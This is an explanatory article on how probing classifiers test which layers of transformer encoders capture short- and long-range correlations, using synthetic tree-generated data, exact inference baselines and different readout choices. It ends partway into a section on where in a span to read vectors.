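# Probing the layers of transformer encoders for correlations at different length scales

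## Transformer encoders, length scales and probes

A transformer encoder is a neural network that takes in a sequence, such as the words of a sentence, and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each element. Each layer of the network revises the vectors from the layer below. Probing tests what information those vectors hold. Researchers pick a property of the input, such as whether a word belongs to a noun phrase, and train a small classifier, the probe, to predict that property from the vectors of a single layer. Repeating this for every layer shows how the probe's score changes with depth.

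In a text, the form of a verb may depend on the word next to it, the meaning of a pronoun on the previous sentence, and the choice of a technical term on the subject of the whole document. One can therefore ask whether an encoder's lower layers handle short-range dependencies and its upper layers long-range ones. In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024) trained small encoders on artificial sequences whose range of correlation they could set, and concluded that successive layers reconstruct correlations at increasingly long scales. Interpreting such a result requires an account of how an encoder moves information between positions, and precise definitions of correlation, length scale and probe.

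### How an encoder builds its vectors

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The text encoder *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. Each token has a learned vector, called its embedding, so "bank" starts with the same vector whether the text is about a river or finance.

The operations that follow ignore token order, so the model also needs information about each token's position. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) added a positional encoding to each embedding. This encoding is a second vector made of sines and cosines of the token's position, at many different wavelengths. They chose this form because the encoding of a position k steps away is a linear function of the encoding at the current position, which should make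 relative distances easy to learn. Learned position vectors worked about as well.

Self-attention then moves information between positions. From each token's vector the layer computes three others, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying with learned matrices. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key, divided by the square root of their length d_k, scores how relevant j is to i. A softmax (exponentiate each score, then divide by the sum) turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and token i receives the average of all the values under those weights. For the whole sequence at once:

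Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Several such "heads" run side by side with different matrices, eight of them in the original model.

A single layer of this kind connects every position with every other, so distance alone doesn't force the layers to handle short scales before long ones. It may still be easier to work out what a paragraph is about after processing its phrases. If the long scales become readable only near the top, training produced that arrangement. Some newer encoders include layers with local attention, which limits how far information can travel in one step. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes one such encoder, ModernBERT, which accepts 8,192 tokens and alternates global attention with local attention.

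After attention comes a feed-forward step, two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinearity between them, which the layer applies to each position separately. Attention is thus the only place where mixing happens, that is, where information from other positions gets into a token's vector. Both steps add their output to their input instead of replacing it, an arrangement known as a residual connection. Leaving out a rescaling called layer normalisation, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write a layer as

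h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′_ℓ)

where MLP is the feed-forward step and h′_ℓ is the vector after attention. Unrolled, the vector at layer ℓ is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added to it. So material from early layers can linger in later ones whether or not anything further up makes use of it, and this will matter for what a probe's success means.

### Context from both sides

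The original transformer was a translation system in which an encoder processed the source sentence and a decoder wrote the translation. The decoder's self-attention sets the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives those tokens zero weight, so each vector depends only on its own token and earlier ones. People now use "encoder" and "decoder" for whole models. Chatbots are mostly decoders, because a model that conditions only on earlier tokens can generate text one token at a time.

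The difference between encoders and decoders matters in practice for questions of length scale. In "the bank of the river", a decoder's vector for "bank" cannot reflect the later word "river" at any layer. In a decoder, the vector for the first token of an eight-token phrase contains no information from the other seven tokens, whereas in an encoder any of the eight vectors may carry information about the entire phrase.

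An encoder that sees context on both sides can't be trained on the usual task of predicting the next token, because the answer would be in view. Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the positions at random and trained the model to recover the original token at each from the final vector there. They replaced the token with a special mask symbol at 80% of the chosen positions and with a random token at 10%, and left it unchanged at the remaining 10%. They didn't mask every chosen position because the mask symbol doesn't appear when people later use the model. This masked-word training uses no labels for phrases, topics or anything else a probe might look for. It rewards the model for using any information that helps narrow down the missing token, however far away that information is.

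Encoders get less attention than decoders, but people still use them widely for classification and search. Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, count 90 million downloads of the base-size BERT in March 2025. They also trained pairs of models that differ only in attention pattern and training task. An encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with a billion on a test of inference between sentences, even after they had retrained the decoder on masked words. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) reports that training on next-token prediction, the usual decoder task, and then on masked words gives better encoders than training on masked words alone. The layers of a current encoder may therefore owe part of their organisation to the decoder task.

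### Correlation and mutual information at a distance

Two tokens are correlated if knowing one changes the odds for the other. Let X be the token at some position and Y the token r places further on. For each pair of symbols a and b, the correlation is

C(a, b) = P(X = a, Y = b) − P(X = a) P(Y = b)

which is zero for every pair when the tokens are independent. With a vocabulary of 30,000 this makes a table of 900 million entries for each distance, so one usually condenses it into a single number, the mutual information:

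I(r) = Σ P(a, b) log₂ ( P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) )

with the sum over all pairs. It gives the number of bits that knowing one token saves in specifying the other. Suppose two symbols are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree three times out of four. Then each supplies about 0.19 bits of the one bit needed to specify the other. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, prefer this measure to the ordinary correlation coefficient for a simple reason: the coefficient requires multiplying and averaging the two quantities, and one cannot multiply "!" by "?".

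A length scale is the number of neighbouring tokens over which a dependence extends. Whether a body of data has a characteristic length scale depends on how I(r), the mutual information between symbols a distance r apart, falls as r grows. In a Markov chain, each symbol depends only on the one before it. Lin and Tegmark proved that if the mutual information in such a chain decays to zero, it eventually does so exponentially, like e^(−r/ξ). The constant ξ is the correlation length, and well beyond it the correlation is negligible. If ξ = 6, going from distance 8 to 16 cuts the mutual information to about a quarter, while going from 64 to 128 cuts it by a factor of about 43,000. A power law, r^(−α), falls by the same factor each time the distance doubles, whether from 8 to 16 or from 800 to 1,600, so it has no characteristic length.

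Hierarchy is one way to get a power law. Imagine a binary tree in which a symbol at the root produces two symbols below it, each of those produces two more, and so on down to a bottom row that forms the sequence. Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, work through a version with only two symbols. There each edge of the tree weakens the correlation by a fixed factor c, so two tokens Δ edges apart have correlation c^Δ. Weak correlations give a mutual information proportional to their square, here c^(2Δ). But to get from one token to another r places away one climbs to their common ancestor and down again, and the height of that climb grows only with the logarithm of r, so that Δ ≈ 2 log₂ r. Putting this in gives

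I(r) ∝ c^(4 log₂ r) = r^(−α), with α = 4 log₂(1/c)

Mutual information decays exponentially with tree distance but as a power law with sequence distance, because tree distance grows only logarithmically with sequence distance. With c = 0.8, the exponent α is about 1.3, so each doubling of the sequence distance reduces the mutual information to about 41% of its previous value.

In such a tree, the scales come in steps. An ancestor at height h, meaning h edges above the tokens, governs a block of 2^h tokens. The last token's lowest common ancestor with any token 4 to 7 positions back is at height 3, and with the token 8 positions back it is at height 4. Kühn and Rosenow measured I(r) on generated sequences of 1,024 tokens and found the expected staircase, with comparable values within each step and a power law across the steps. Garnier-Brun and colleagues, whose grammar has four symbols where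 Kühn and Rosenow's has sixteen, see no staircase in their data, so the scales defined by the tree cannot be read off their curve.

Real data often show similar correlations. Lin and Tegmark found roughly power-law curves for English and French text, a Bach partita and a human chromosome. Such curves seem to be weak evidence of an underlying tree, at least for syntax. In *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) tested the premises of the argument that links power laws to trees, using about a million parsed sentences of newspaper English. The argument requires correlation between grammatical categories to fall exponentially with distance in the parse tree, but it fell as a power law. It also requires distance in the sentence to grow exponentially with distance in the tree. Because English parse trees lean heavily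 to one side, it grew only as roughly the 0.72 power. Wikipedia and a Japanese corpus gave similar results. Nakaishi and colleagues leave open the possibility that the hierarchy of paragraphs and sections might explain the power law instead. Either way, researchers can't use a power law in a corpus to work out which units to look for, and have to rely on linguistics or knowledge of how the data were made.

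Measures on pairs of tokens can also miss dependencies that involve more than two tokens. If two tokens are independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they match, every pair has zero mutual information, yet any two tokens determine the third. Kühn and Rosenow acknowledge that their own measurements have this limit, since language can contain dependencies spread over many tokens that no two-token statistic detects.

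### From a correlation to a label

A probe needs a correct label for each example. The mutual information I(r) between tokens at distance r can't provide one, because it is a property of a whole body of data and not of a single sentence. Studies described as probing for correlations therefore nearly always probe for a latent variable, an unobserved quantity in the process that generated the data. A latent variable makes the tokens depend on one another and has a definite value for each sequence. In text, it might be the type of a phrase or the topic of a document, though strictly these are linguists' stand-ins for whatever the writer had in mind. In tree-generated data, it is an ancestor of the tokens in the tree.

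Probing for a latent variable, such as a document's topic, is a reasonable substitute for probing for correlations between tokens. If two tokens depend on each other only through a latent variable, they cannot share more information with each other than either shares with that variable, so strongly correlated tokens must carry evidence about it. But a vector that predicts a document's topic need not contain anything about how word 3 and word 300 are correlated. A topic can often be guessed from a few words, so predicting a label that describes a long stretch of text does not by itself show that the encoder has combined information across that stretch.

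### The probe

In its basic form a probe is the simplest classifier in common use. Given a vector h from some layer and a label with D possible values, it computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix with D rows, b is a vector of D constants, and p gives a probability for each value of the label. Researchers run labelled sequences through the trained encoder, store the vectors, and fit W and b so that the correct values get high probability. Then they score the probe on sequences it has not met. The encoder itself stays frozen: no correction from the probe's errors flows back into it, since otherwise the encoder would learn the label and the measurement would alter its object. Every layer and every label gets a separate probe. A twelve-layer encoder with three labels, counting the embeddings as layer zero, needs 39 of them, and the thirteen scores for one label make up its layer profile.

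Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the method its usual form and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They worked on image classifiers. In one with fifty layers, the probes' error in identifying the pictured object fell almost steadily with depth, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, although the middle layers were not explicitly trained to make the object easy to classify. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces similar ideas in language research to 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, and to 2016 work on the internal states of translation systems. Belinkov also rightly complains that researchers in this field write about the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of information without defining these terms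 precisely.

### Present, readable, used

Three claims are easily confused here. The weakest is that a vector contains information about a label, meaning that the mutual information between the two is above zero. Establishing this for a whole layer reveals little, because each layer is computed only from the layer below and so cannot contain more information about the label than that layer did. Everything that could be inferred about a text's topic is already in the embeddings and positions. A single token's vector, however, can gain information, because attention can bring it in from other tokens. A rising profile for one token's vector may therefore mean that information has arrived from other tokens, whereas a rising profile for all the vectors together can only mean that the information has changed form.

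The second claim, that the information is *readable* by a given probe, concerns that form. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it readable with a photograph of a lion printed out as raw computer code, in which nobody could quickly recognize the lion. Readability depends on both the vector and the kind of probe. If a label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign, the probe above can do no better than guess, while a probe with one nonlinear layer can get it right every time. In what follows, *linearly readable* means readable by a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, with at most a softmax on top. A low score shows that one kind of probe failed with the training data it had, but the information may still be present.

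The strongest claim is that the model *uses* the information, so that its output would change if the information did. Even a high probe score cannot establish this. The probe and the encoder's upper layers take the same vector as input but may use different information from it, and residual connections can preserve information long after it has stopped being useful to the model. Barez and colleagues call such information "leftover". Belinkov's review describes experiments in which probes could learn to predict a property even though the models had been trained on data where it didn't help with the task. To find out whether an encoder relies on the information a probe has extracted, one has to change the vector and see what happens to the output.

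## Choosing data and labels for each length scale

Interpreting a probe's score requires two reference values for each label. The floor is the best score possible from some smaller stretch of the input, such as one token or half a phrase, and the ceiling is the best score possible from the whole stretch that the label describes. A score above the floor shows that the vector holds information from beyond the smaller stretch. For example, suppose a probe names a document's topic correctly 85% of the time from the vector of a single word. That score would be striking if the word alone gave 20%, but would show nothing if the word alone also gave 85%.

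Nobody can calculate either value exactly for ordinary text, because the process that generated it is unknown and the labels are annotators' judgements. Artificial sequences generated from a tree avoid both problems. The program that writes the tokens also records every hidden symbol above them, which gives an error-free label at every scale. Because the program's probabilities are known, exact inference gives the best possible score from any subset of the tokens.

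### The filtered tree model

Garnier-Brun and colleagues generate each sequence from the top down. They draw a root symbol x₀ from a vocabulary of q symbols with probabilities p₀. The root produces an ordered pair of children from the same vocabulary. The q × q × q transition tensor M gives the probability M_abc that a parent with symbol a produces b on the left and c on the right. Each child then produces its own pair using the same tensor. After ℓ generations, the bottom row has 2^ℓ symbols, called leaves, which are the encoder's input tokens. The main experiments use q = 4 and ℓ = 4, which gives 16 tokens with 15 hidden symbols above them.

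The tensor's construction divides the q² possible pairs of children into q sets of equal size, one for each parent. With four symbols, each parent can produce four of the 16 pairs. The rules are non-overlapping because no pair belongs to two parents, so anyone who has the table can look up the parent of each pair of leaves, then the parent of each pair of parents, and so on to the root. Within a parent's set, the pairs have unequal probabilities. Garnier-Brun and colleagues draw a Gaussian random number for every allowed pair, exponentiate it, and divide by the sum over the set.

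These unequal probabilities are the only source of correlation between the tokens. Every pair has some parent, so all 4^16 sequences can occur. If the root symbols were equally likely, and so were the four pairs under each parent, every sequence would have the same probability and the tokens would be independent.

The filter level k, a whole number from 0 to ℓ, controls how far the branching correlations extend. At k = 0 the tree stays as it is. For larger k the process skips the generations between the root and depth k, and draws each of the 2^k symbols at depth k separately, given only the root. To get the right probabilities for these draws, one first sums the tensor over the child that is not on the path:

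M^L_ab = Σ_c M_abc  and  M^R_ac = Σ_b M_abc

and then multiplies the resulting matrices along the path from the root. A symbol that lies to the left and then to the right of the root, for instance, takes its probabilities from the row for x₀ in the product M^L M^R. Below depth k the ordinary rules apply. Given the root, each position has the same symbol probabilities as in the full tree, but strong correlations survive only within blocks of 2^(ℓ−k) tokens. For 16 tokens that means two blocks of eight at k = 1, four blocks of four at k = 2, eight pairs at k = 3, and single tokens at k = 4.

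The blocks are still not independent, because they share a root, so some correlation runs across the whole sequence at every filter level. The filter also changes which labels exist. With k = 2, a 16-token sequence has only a root and ancestors at heights 1 and 2, and its leaves no longer determine the root with certainty. Filtered data are useful for checking whether encoders learn long-range correlations from their training data. If they do, an encoder trained on filtered sequences should do badly on the high ancestors of unfiltered ones, as Garnier-Brun and colleagues' encoders did.

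### Exact inference with belief propagation

When the leaves don't determine a hidden symbol, finding the best guess requires a sum over all the other hidden symbols. The 16-token tree has 15 hidden symbols, which have about a billion possible combinations per sequence. Belief propagation avoids listing them by passing short vectors of q numbers, called messages, along the edges of the tree, first upward from the leaves and then downward from the root.

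The upward message u(a) at a node is the probability of the leaves below it, given that the node has symbol a. At an observed leaf it is 1 for the observed symbol and 0 for the others, while at a masked leaf all entries are equal. A parent's message combines those of its two children:

u(a) = Σ_bc M_abc u_left(b) u_right(c)

The downward message d(a) has the evidence from everywhere else: it is the joint probability of the node's symbol being a and of all the leaves outside its block. At the root it equals p₀. A left child's message combines its parent's downward message with its sibling's upward one:

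d_left(b) = Σ_ac M_abc d(a) u_right(c)

The probability of symbol a at a node, given the whole sequence, is proportional to u(a) × d(a). One upward and one downward pass give this probability for every node, with computation proportional to the size of the tree. In the filtered part, 2^k nodes connect directly to the root, so the root's message is a product of 2^k incoming messages. Garnier-Brun and colleagues count 2(ℓ − k + 1) steps in all.

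Keeping the two messages separate gives two reference scores. The upward message, weighted by how common each symbol is at that node, gives the ceiling from the node's own block. The product of both messages gives the best score from the entire sequence, which can be higher. In the unfiltered tree, both scores are 100% when all the leaves are visible, because the block already determines the ancestor. Masking one leaf generally removes that certainty, so one should calculate the ceiling on the sequences exactly as the encoder receives them.

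One can also run belief propagation with deliberately incomplete knowledge. Garnier-Brun and colleagues apply the version for filter level k to unfiltered sequences, which gives the accuracy of inference that uses the correlations within blocks of 2^(ℓ−k) tokens but ignores the branching above them. This reference differs from a floor because all the tokens are available and only the rules linking the blocks are missing.

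The references change again for decoder-only models. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes next-token prediction with the same two passes. The upward evidence comes from the tokens seen so far, and the algorithm sums over the unseen ones. A decoder's vector in the middle of a block therefore has a lower ceiling than one at its end, whereas in an encoder every position in the block has the same ceiling.

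### A copying tree with numbers

The simplest tree for calculating floors and ceilings has two symbols, +1 and −1, equally likely at the root. Each child copies its parent's symbol with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite symbol otherwise. *Reconstruction on trees and spin glass transition* describes such a tree as carrying a signal from the root through noisy channels, where the task is to guess the signal from what arrives at the leaves. Unlike the filtered tree, this one allows overlap, because a parent with either symbol can produce any pair of child symbols.

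The average product of a parent and its child is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is their correlation and so the factor c of the two-symbol tree described earlier. Two leaves whose nearest common ancestor is at height j are 2j edges apart, so their correlation is 0.8^(2j) = 0.64^j, or 0.64, 0.41, 0.26 and 0.17 for the first four heights. In terms of the block size n = 2^j this is

0.64^(log₂ n) = n^(−0.64)

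which is a power law with half the exponent given earlier for the mutual information. (That the exponent also begins with 0.64 is a coincidence: it is log₂(1/0.64) ≈ 0.644.)

A leaf and its ancestor at height h have correlation 0.8^h, so guessing that the ancestor has the leaf's symbol is right with probability (1 + 0.8^h)/2, or 0.90, 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705 for heights 1 to 4. A probe can reach these accuracies from a vector that encodes only its own token. Accuracy would therefore decline smoothly with height even if the encoder had mixed no information between tokens, and it would be easy to mistake this decline for a sign that a layer encodes the short scales and has begun to encode the long ones.

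Now take the ancestor at height 2, which governs four leaves in two sibling pairs. One might expect a pair to do better than a single leaf. But if the second leaf agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the evidence is balanced and one may as well keep the first leaf's symbol. So the pair also gives 0.82. The calculation confirms this. If the ancestor is +1, its child is +1 with probability 0.9, and the pair below is (+1, +1) with probability

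0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.73

Both leaves are −1 with probability 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, and they disagree in the remaining 0.18 of cases. Counting half of the disagreements as correct by chance gives 0.73 + 0.09 = 0.82.

With all four leaves, each pair points to the right symbol with probability 0.73, to the wrong one with probability 0.09, and to neither with probability 0.18. Given the ancestor, the two pairs are independent. The evidence favours the right symbol if both pairs point to it, or if one does and the other is undecided:

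0.73² + 2 × 0.73 × 0.18 = 0.796

It balances if the pairs contradict each other or are both undecided:

2 × 0.73 × 0.09 + 0.18² = 0.164

Guessing is correct in half of the balanced cases, so the best accuracy is 0.796 + 0.082 = 0.878. Only a score above 0.82 shows that the vector contains information from beyond the pair. Repeating the calculation up the tree gives the following accuracies.

| Height of ancestor | Tokens in block | One leaf | Half the block | Whole block |
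|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.878 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.705 | 0.791 | 0.854 |

At height 1 the floor and the ceiling coincide, so a probe's accuracy can't show whether the two leaves have been combined. At height 4, a probe that scores 0.78 is well above what one leaf allows, but a vector could reach that score with information from only one half of the block. The gap between the last two columns is about 0.06 at heights 2 to 4. With 1,000 independent test examples, the standard error of such a score is about 0.012, which is small enough to detect the whole gap but not a small part of it.

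Accuracy is a coarse measure here. Two leaves from different pairs also give 0.82 for the height-2 ancestor, so a score of 0.82 doesn't rule out mixing across the block. Three leaves already give the ceiling of 0.878, so reaching it doesn't show that the vector has information from all four. Cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ of the probability given to the correct symbol, distinguishes these cases, so it makes sense to report it along with accuracy. With the best possible probabilities, cross-entropy is 0.68 bits for one leaf, 0.59 for a sibling pair, 0.48 for two leaves from different pairs, 0.42 for three leaves and 0.37 for all four.

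A probe can exceed the block's ceiling. If the sequence has eight tokens, the four leaves of the neighbouring block carry information about the ancestor through the shared parent at height 3. This information helps only when the ancestor's own leaves are balanced, but it raises the best accuracy from 0.878 to about 0.917. The downward message therefore affects the best prediction, and a score of 0.90 would mean that the vector contained information from tokens outside the block.

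The copying tree has a weakness as a test of hierarchical processing. For four leaves, the best guess at the height-2 ancestor is the majority symbol, regardless of order, so a layer that averaged the tokens would reach the ceiling without grouping them into pairs. In the filtered tree, the order of a pair affects which parent it has, so counting symbols is not enough to recover the ancestors.

High ancestors are worth probing only if the leaves retain information about them, which depends on the correlation θ between parent and child. *The Kesten-Stigum Reconstruction Bound Is Tight for Roughly Symmetric Binary Channels* reports that the leaves of a binary copying tree retain information about the root at any depth if and only if 2θ² > 1. With θ = 0.8, 2θ² is 1.28, so the whole-block accuracy levels off above one half even as the one-leaf accuracy falls towards it. If children copied their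 parents with a probability below about 0.854, both accuracies would fall to one half as the tree grew deeper, and a chance-level probe score for a high ancestor would reflect the data rather than the encoder.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

These quantities are easier to predict by formula in a closely related family of trees. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) defines the Random Hierarchy Model by a fixed tree in which every hidden symbol produces s children. There are v symbols at each level, and each hidden symbol has m equally likely rules. As in the filtered tree, no two parents can produce the same group of children. But every level has its own vocabulary and randomly chosen rules, whereas the filtered tree uses a single tensor throughout.

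Correlations also arise differently in the Random Hierarchy Model, where they come from the groups of children that no rule produces. If the rules produced every possible group with equal probability, the tokens would be independent. *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired* (Cagnetta and Wyart, 2024) shows that for large v and m, the typical correlation between two tokens depends only on the height of their nearest common ancestor and falls by a factor of m with each additional level. With m = 8 and pairs of children, doubling the distance divides the correlation by eight, which is a much steeper power law than the copying tree's.

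This has a practical consequence for the choice of training data. A correlation is measurable only if it exceeds the sampling noise, which shrinks with the square root of the number of sequences P. Equating the two gives

P ≈ v m^(2h−1) / (1 − m/v^(s−1))

for correlations through an ancestor at height h. With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, that is about 340 sequences for height 1, 22,000 for height 2 and 1.4 million for height 3. Cagnetta and Wyart found matching steps in the learning curves of transformers trained to predict the last token. An encoder trained on 100,000 such sequences might have no readable height-3 ancestors simply because it never had the data to discover them.

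The model also provides reference values for token prediction. Cagnetta and Wyart calculate the average number of symbols that could fill the last position of a block, given the rest of the block. For the same settings, their formula gives about 8.7 candidates given the one preceding token, 3.1 given the preceding three and 1.7 given the preceding seven. The logarithm of each number is an upper bound on the lowest loss achievable with that context, so a model whose loss is slightly below the bound hasn't necessarily used a longer context. Showing that it has would require the exact value of the lowest achievable loss.

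### Trees of varying shape

Phrases in a sentence vary in length, so they don't fit fixed blocks of 2, 4 and 8 words. The standard tool for data with variable structure is a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules, each with a probability, for replacing a hidden symbol with a string of other symbols. Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, extend the Random Hierarchy Model to variable structure by giving every hidden symbol some rules with two children and some with three. A tree of depth L then yields between 2^L and 3^L tokens.

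Height is now only a rough guide to length, because the ranges overlap: an ancestor at height 2 governs four to nine tokens, and one at height 3 governs eight to 27. A label must therefore specify a span as well as a symbol. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) use synthetic grammars that produce strings of up to 729 tokens. For each token at every level, they record the symbol of its ancestor, which of the level's subtrees it belongs to, and whether it is the last token in that subtree. Probing separately for the end-of-subtree label tests whether the model has found the boundaries.

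Local ambiguity can make them hard to find. Suppose one hidden symbol can produce the triple abc and another the pair ab. The tokens abc may then be a single group, or the pair ab followed by the start of the next group. The same ambiguity occurs in English. In "the complex houses", an example from Parley and colleagues, "houses" looks like a noun until the rest of the sentence shows that it is a verb.

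Belief propagation requires a known tree, so the inside-outside algorithm replaces it. Its inside probability α(A, i, j) is the probability that symbol A produces exactly the tokens from i to j. For rules with two children,

α(A, i, j) = Σ_BC Σ_k P(A → BC) α(B, i, k) α(C, k+1, j)

This is the upward message of belief propagation with an extra sum over k, the place where the span divides. The outside probability β(A, i, j) corresponds to the downward message and covers the tokens to the left and right of the span. The product of the inside and outside probabilities, divided by the probability of the sentence, is the probability that A governs that span. The number of spans grows with the square of the sentence length and the number of dividing points per span grows with the length, so the running time grows with its cube. Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) prove in *Do Transformers Parse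 while Predicting the Masked Word?* that this algorithm achieves the lowest possible masked-word loss on data from such a grammar. The reference algorithm for probing is therefore also optimal for the encoder's training task, though an encoder might approach that optimum by other means.

Exact inference can still leave a label uncertain. If the grammar uses a large enough fraction f of the possible pairs and triples, whole sentences have several valid trees with different roots, which lowers the best possible accuracy for predicting the root. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, puts the onset at around f = 3/8 for a vocabulary of 16, and trains decoder-only models at f = 1/4, where the complete sentence usually determines its structure. Even at f = 1/4, local ambiguity affects the short-range reference.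 The best loss for predicting the last token from the two before it is about 0.69 nats (units of natural logarithm) when the tree shape is fixed and about 1.21 nats when groups of two and three are mixed, so a floor calculated for a fixed tree would be wrong for a varying one.

Parley also calculates scores for an algorithm with partial knowledge of the rules. The algorithm receives the true rules for the lower levels and an average over all possible rules for the upper levels, so it retains the short-range structure and almost none of the long-range structure. This serves roughly the same purpose for varying trees as a mismatched filter level does for fixed trees.

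### Labels in natural data

In text, the usual labels, from short scales to long, are the class of a word, the type or extent of a phrase, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of a document. These labels differ in many respects besides scale, so plotting a probe's score on each one against the layer does not reliably show at which layer information at each scale becomes available.

The labels differ first in how easily they can be predicted from a short stretch of text. Most English words nearly always belong to one word class, so a probe on the bare embeddings predicts word class well, and only ambiguous words such as "houses" require context. Phrase types can be almost as easy to predict. Allen-Zhu and Li note that an English adverb followed by an adjective almost always forms an adjective phrase, which is one reason they prefer their own grammars. The word "however" may be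 enough to identify a contrast between two sentences, and a few words may identify a topic.

Class balance also varies. If 70% of the sentence pairs in a collection have the same relation, always guessing that relation scores 0.70, while always guessing one of 20 equally common topics scores 0.05. Phrase labels are very uneven. Zhao and colleagues used a grammar of about 1,600 hidden symbols learned from the Penn Treebank, a collection of hand-parsed newspaper sentences. Keeping only the 20 most frequent phrase symbols and 45 word-level ones lowered agreement with the hand-drawn trees from 79 to 72 out of 100. For trees, the trivial baseline of always branching to the right, without looking at the words, scores just under 40 on the same scale.

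Exact inference with the full grammar achieved those 79 points. The algorithm is optimal for sentences that the grammar generates, but newspaper English is not a sample from the grammar, so exactness guarantees less on natural data. Annotators' errors lower the attainable score further. If a tenth of the labels in a two-way task are wrong at random, a probe that always finds the true answer will score 0.90. Annotators probably disagree more over how two sentences relate than over whether a word is a noun, so noise tends to lower scores more for long scales than for short ones. This would make long-range information look scarce in the encoder even if it were all there.

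Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing labels of the same kind at different scales. *Derivational Probing (2025)* compares small syntactic structures, such as a subject noun phrase, with the larger structure that connects the main verb to its direct dependents. Because both come from the same kind of annotation, a difference between their layer profiles is easier to interpret than a difference between the profiles for word class and topic. Sampling the classes equally and giving every probe the same number of training examples also helps.

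Floors require more work because there is no formula for them. In practice, one can train a strong classifier on truncated input (a single word, a phrase, or one sentence of a pair) and use its score as the floor. This estimate can be too low, since a better classifier might find evidence that this one misses, so a probe score slightly above it proves little. The ceiling can be set at the rate at which annotators agree with each other.

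Another option is to do without human labels. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measures how long hidden variables remain encoded in decoder-only models. For Random Hierarchy Model data, it uses the true hidden symbols. For real text, where the true hidden variables are unknown, it uses features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each internal vector as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These features cover many time scales, but they come from the vectors of the model under study, so a probe that recovers them is weak evidence that the model has captured structure that exists independently in the text.

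## Choosing which vectors to read

Researchers have to choose a probe's input as well as the label it predicts. A four-layer encoder turns a 16-token sequence into 80 vectors, counting the embeddings, and a researcher can give the probe one vector from a layer, all 16, or some summary of them. This choice affects the layer profile so much that two sound studies of the same encoder and label can produce different profiles.

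### One token, all tokens or an average

Garnier-Brun and colleagues read single tokens' vectors to test whether attention has mixed in information from other positions, since a score above the one-token floor requires that information. They trained some encoders to name the root from all 16 final vectors together, and others to restore a masked token from the final vector at its own position. An encoder trained to name the root can spread its computation over the positions in many ways, and no single vector needs to contain the ancestors at every height. They therefore probed the encoders trained on masked tokens. A low single-token score in an encoder trained to classify whole sequences would be weak evidence that it had failed to work out the ancestors.

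One can instead concatenate all of a layer's vectors and give the probe the result. This input contains nearly the whole sequence at every layer, so the score depends only on whether this kind of probe can extract the label. In the copying tree, where a majority vote among four tokens is the best guess at their ancestor, a linear probe would reach the ceiling of 0.878 from the embeddings, before the first layer. In the filtered tree, a weighted sum of two tokens generally can't reproduce the lookup table that gives their parent. There a linear probe would improve with depth, but only because the layers had put the ancestors into a form it could read more easily.

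Mean pooling, which averages the vectors over positions, favours labels that stay the same over long stretches. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a part that is constant over a 512-token document and a part that is constant within each four-token phrase and independent between phrases. Averaging leaves the document part unchanged, but the phrase part becomes an average of 128 independent draws, which shrinks its typical size by a factor of √128, or about 11. Topic would then be easier to read from the pooled vector than phrase type, even if both were equally clear in every token's vector.

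Mean pooling also gives the probe information from the whole text at layer zero, where the average of the embeddings in effect gives the frequency of each word. The position vectors add the same constant for every text of a given length, so this average has no information about word order. But word frequencies are often enough to identify a topic, so a pooled probe may do well at predicting topic before attention has mixed any information between tokens.

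In BERT and many other encoders, a probe can also read the special classification token placed in front of the text. This token's embedding is the same for every input, so a probe on it performs at chance at layer zero and can improve only as attention brings information in. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal et al., 2026) compared readouts in 25 text models, mostly encoders, on 13 datasets. The best layer was an early one in 61.1% of runs with mean pooling and a late one in 66.8% of runs with the classification token. The two sets of runs differed somewhat in models and tasks, so the readout may not account for the whole difference. But the same reversal appeared within one group of models, encoders trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Their best layer was early with mean pooling and near the final layer with the classification token.

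### Where in the span to read

Because a decoder's vectors contain nothing from later tokens, a probe for a block's ancestor should read the block's last token or a later one. In an encoder the ancestor could be in every vector of the block or in just one, so a low score at a single position doesn't show that the layer lacks it.

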